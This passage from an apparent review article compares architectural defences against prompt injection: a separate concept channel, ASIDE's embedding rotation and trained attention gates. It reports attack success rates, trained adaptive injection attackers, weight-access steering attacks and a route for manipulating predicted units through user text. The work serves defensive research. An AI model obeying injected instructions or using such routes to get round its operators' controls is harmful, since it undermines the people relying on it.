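It also leaves open how much of the benefit comes from the separate channel. Mancelle used its units throughout pretraining, and Korbak's results suggest that this can strengthen a label even when the label shares a stream with the text. The researchers did not train a model that saw the same 844 units as ordinary tokens in pretraining, which would have separated the effect of the channel from the effect of pretraining with the units.

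Adding a channel to a finished model has given mixed results. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, added layers to Llama-3.1-8B that look up the system prompt directly, and trained only those layers. The attack success rate on InjecAgent barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.9%. The success rate of many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests, rose from 10% to 25%. It rose to 38% when the added layers had the same total size but no access to the system prompt, so that access seems to have limited the damage done by the extra training. An attacker's text could still reach the rest of the model, and Li writes that the method is "not a hard security boundary".

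### What the channel costs

On a combined score from six benchmarks, Mancelle-3B reached 0.317 and a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B reached 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small dataset, which Mancelle went through almost ten times. Results from the smaller models cast doubt on this explanation, because Mancelle-400M scored 0.154 and the ordinary model 0.221 after training on the same documents for the same number of steps. Another ordinary model, with the same decoder as Mancelle-400M but no encoder, scored 0.213. The channel itself may therefore reduce a model's general ability, at least at this size.

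Labelling the data also takes a lot of storage and compute. The compressed dataset for Mancelle-3B takes up 2.7 terabytes, and producing it used 5 to 10% of the compute budget. That share was low because the researchers reused each label many times. If every training document were new, labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Ways around the channel

The one-way connection does not protect against someone who can write inside the network. For each token, Mancelle's decoder adds extra vectors at 14 layers. When the optimiser could set these vectors freely, Mancelle kept only 28% of its concept score. More than a third of the resulting numbers fell outside the range of real tokens, so typed text could not reproduce this attack. Subtracting a concept's direction from the decoder's activations removed up to 39% of the concept while fluency stayed above 80% of its original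 level. Several ordinary steering methods lost a similar amount. An operator who hosts the model can prevent both attacks, but someone who has the weights could also just change the units.

Ordinary users might have an easier route through the model's own predictions. If the operator does not set the units, Mancelle predicts them from the text, much of which users write. The belief p(f | context) from the mixture formula then matters again. A long stretch of forum chatter would presumably lead the model to predict units typical of a forum. Castillo and colleagues expect that deliberately manipulating the predictions would require access to the model's internals. Their trained attacker's text could affect the predictions, but at the strength they tested, the concept's units replaced the predictions in the reply, so the experiment barely tested this route. Fixing the units throughout a reply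 closes the route but forces one concept into everything, as in the answer about Kobe beef.

The units also can't express most of an operator's rules. They describe what the next passage is like, so an instruction such as "never state wholesale prices" would still have to be text. A request hidden in a web page enters the decoder the same way as a request from the user. The Mancelle experiments did not include prompt injections of this kind.

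### Rotating the data

ASIDE addresses injection more directly by marking which tokens are data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the vector that a token receives when it is part of an email, document or tool result. The application labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and the model rotates the vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

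If a token with the vector (3, 1) appeared in an email, its vector would be rotated to (−1, 3). The two vectors are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no parameters, and an attacker can't prevent it by typing a marker, because the marker would be rotated too.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. The separation score is how often a model follows that instruction in the instruction part but ignores it in the data part. ASIDE's gains over standard versions of the models ranged from 12.3 percentage points on Llama 2 7B to 44.1 on Mistral 7B.

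The table shows average attack success rates on four tests of injected instructions. The standard models had markers around the data and a prompt explaining the markers.

| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, program code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

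ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to each data token, lowered these rates by no more than 2 points. A classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly in ISE's first layer, but in later layers it did little better than on a standard model. With ASIDE, the difference between instructions and data remained easier to detect. This difference also affected the model's behavior, since the model followed an injected instruction almost twice as often when the researchers gave that instruction unrotated vectors.

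ASIDE might also make the spellings found by search in Zhan's experiments less effective. Those attacks used ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to a reserved marker's, and the rotation would move them away from it. An attacker could search again for tokens that resemble the marker after rotation, but no one seems to have tried this.

ASIDE's original tests used single requests. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*, the model completed only 10% of AgentDojo's agent tasks, because it often failed to produce usable tool calls. Its score on a hard knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt also fell, from 68.3% to 52.1%. They suspect the fine-tuning is the cause, because it changed the whole model using only short, single-turn conversations.

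### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues instead left the model's parameters unchanged and trained small gates on its attention. Each attention layer has many heads, each with its own weights for the earlier tokens. The gates multiply each weight by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token is trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. The head then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

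Suppose a head gives half its attention to the user's request and half to an injected one. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the shares become 0.5 / 0.55 and 0.05 / 0.55, or 91% and 9%. Another head might keep its gates equal so the model can still read and summarise the untrusted text. The gates total 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B and 18,432 for gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers compared the gates with a recent version of SecAlign. Their adaptive attacker was a language model trained to write injections for InjecAgent. The table gives the results for the strongest attacker in each case and scores on the knowledge test with worked examples.

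| Measure | Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attack success | Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Knowledge test | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Knowledge test | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The same kind of attack reached 36% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The low rates for the gated models may partly reflect a weakness in the attacker's training. An attacker trained directly against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 3.2% of the time in training, so it had few successes to learn from. The strongest attacks on the gated models came from attackers trained against SecAlign.

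An attacker with access to the weights did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds developing an attack specifically against the gates. The attack reached a 50% success rate, but it needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model or SecAlign.

### Does separation give a guarantee?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can't guarantee perfect protection while instructions and data share one set of vectors. The word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt and in a malicious email, so the vector alone does not reveal its source. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

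½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same vector and 0 if they produce the same vectors equally often. With a TV of 0.8, the guess would be wrong 10% of the time. Developers can also train on only a limited number of ways to phrase an attack, and correct behaviour on those does not prove correct behaviour on the rest.

The argument shows that training cannot provide a guarantee, but does not prove that every such model has a working attack. It also assumes that trusted and untrusted text remain partly indistinguishable in the model's deeper layers. Edelman's hand-built network is a counterexample for the narrower task of naming the speaker. It uses shared vectors and always succeeds, as long as the tokenizer keeps reserved markers out of untrusted text.

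Pant and colleagues exempt designs with separate encoders and tightly limited connections, designs that block attention from untrusted text, and systems in which an outside program authorises actions. They name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. ASIDE makes the label impossible to forge, but rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions, and 28% or more of the injections in the StruQ tests succeeded. Mancelle has a similar limit because its decoder combines the units with the text, and either can influence the reply.

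### Larger models

These tests covered models of up to 3 billion parameters for the separate encoder, 20 billion for ASIDE and 70 billion for the attention gates. None of the three has published results on a current frontier model.

Results from the two Mancelle models do not establish a trend with size. The smaller model scored higher for steering, but it used a different vocabulary of 2,074 units. A larger model can predict more from the text alone, so it might gain less from the units and learn to rely on them less. But it might also use them more precisely.

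After pretraining, Mancelle was only fine-tuned on example conversations. Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with tools, which could weaken the decoder's reliance on the units if the operator's settings rarely affect the reward. Testing this would require a new pretraining run. The attention gates would take much less compute to test on a frontier model, because its developer could add them to the finished model and train only the gates.
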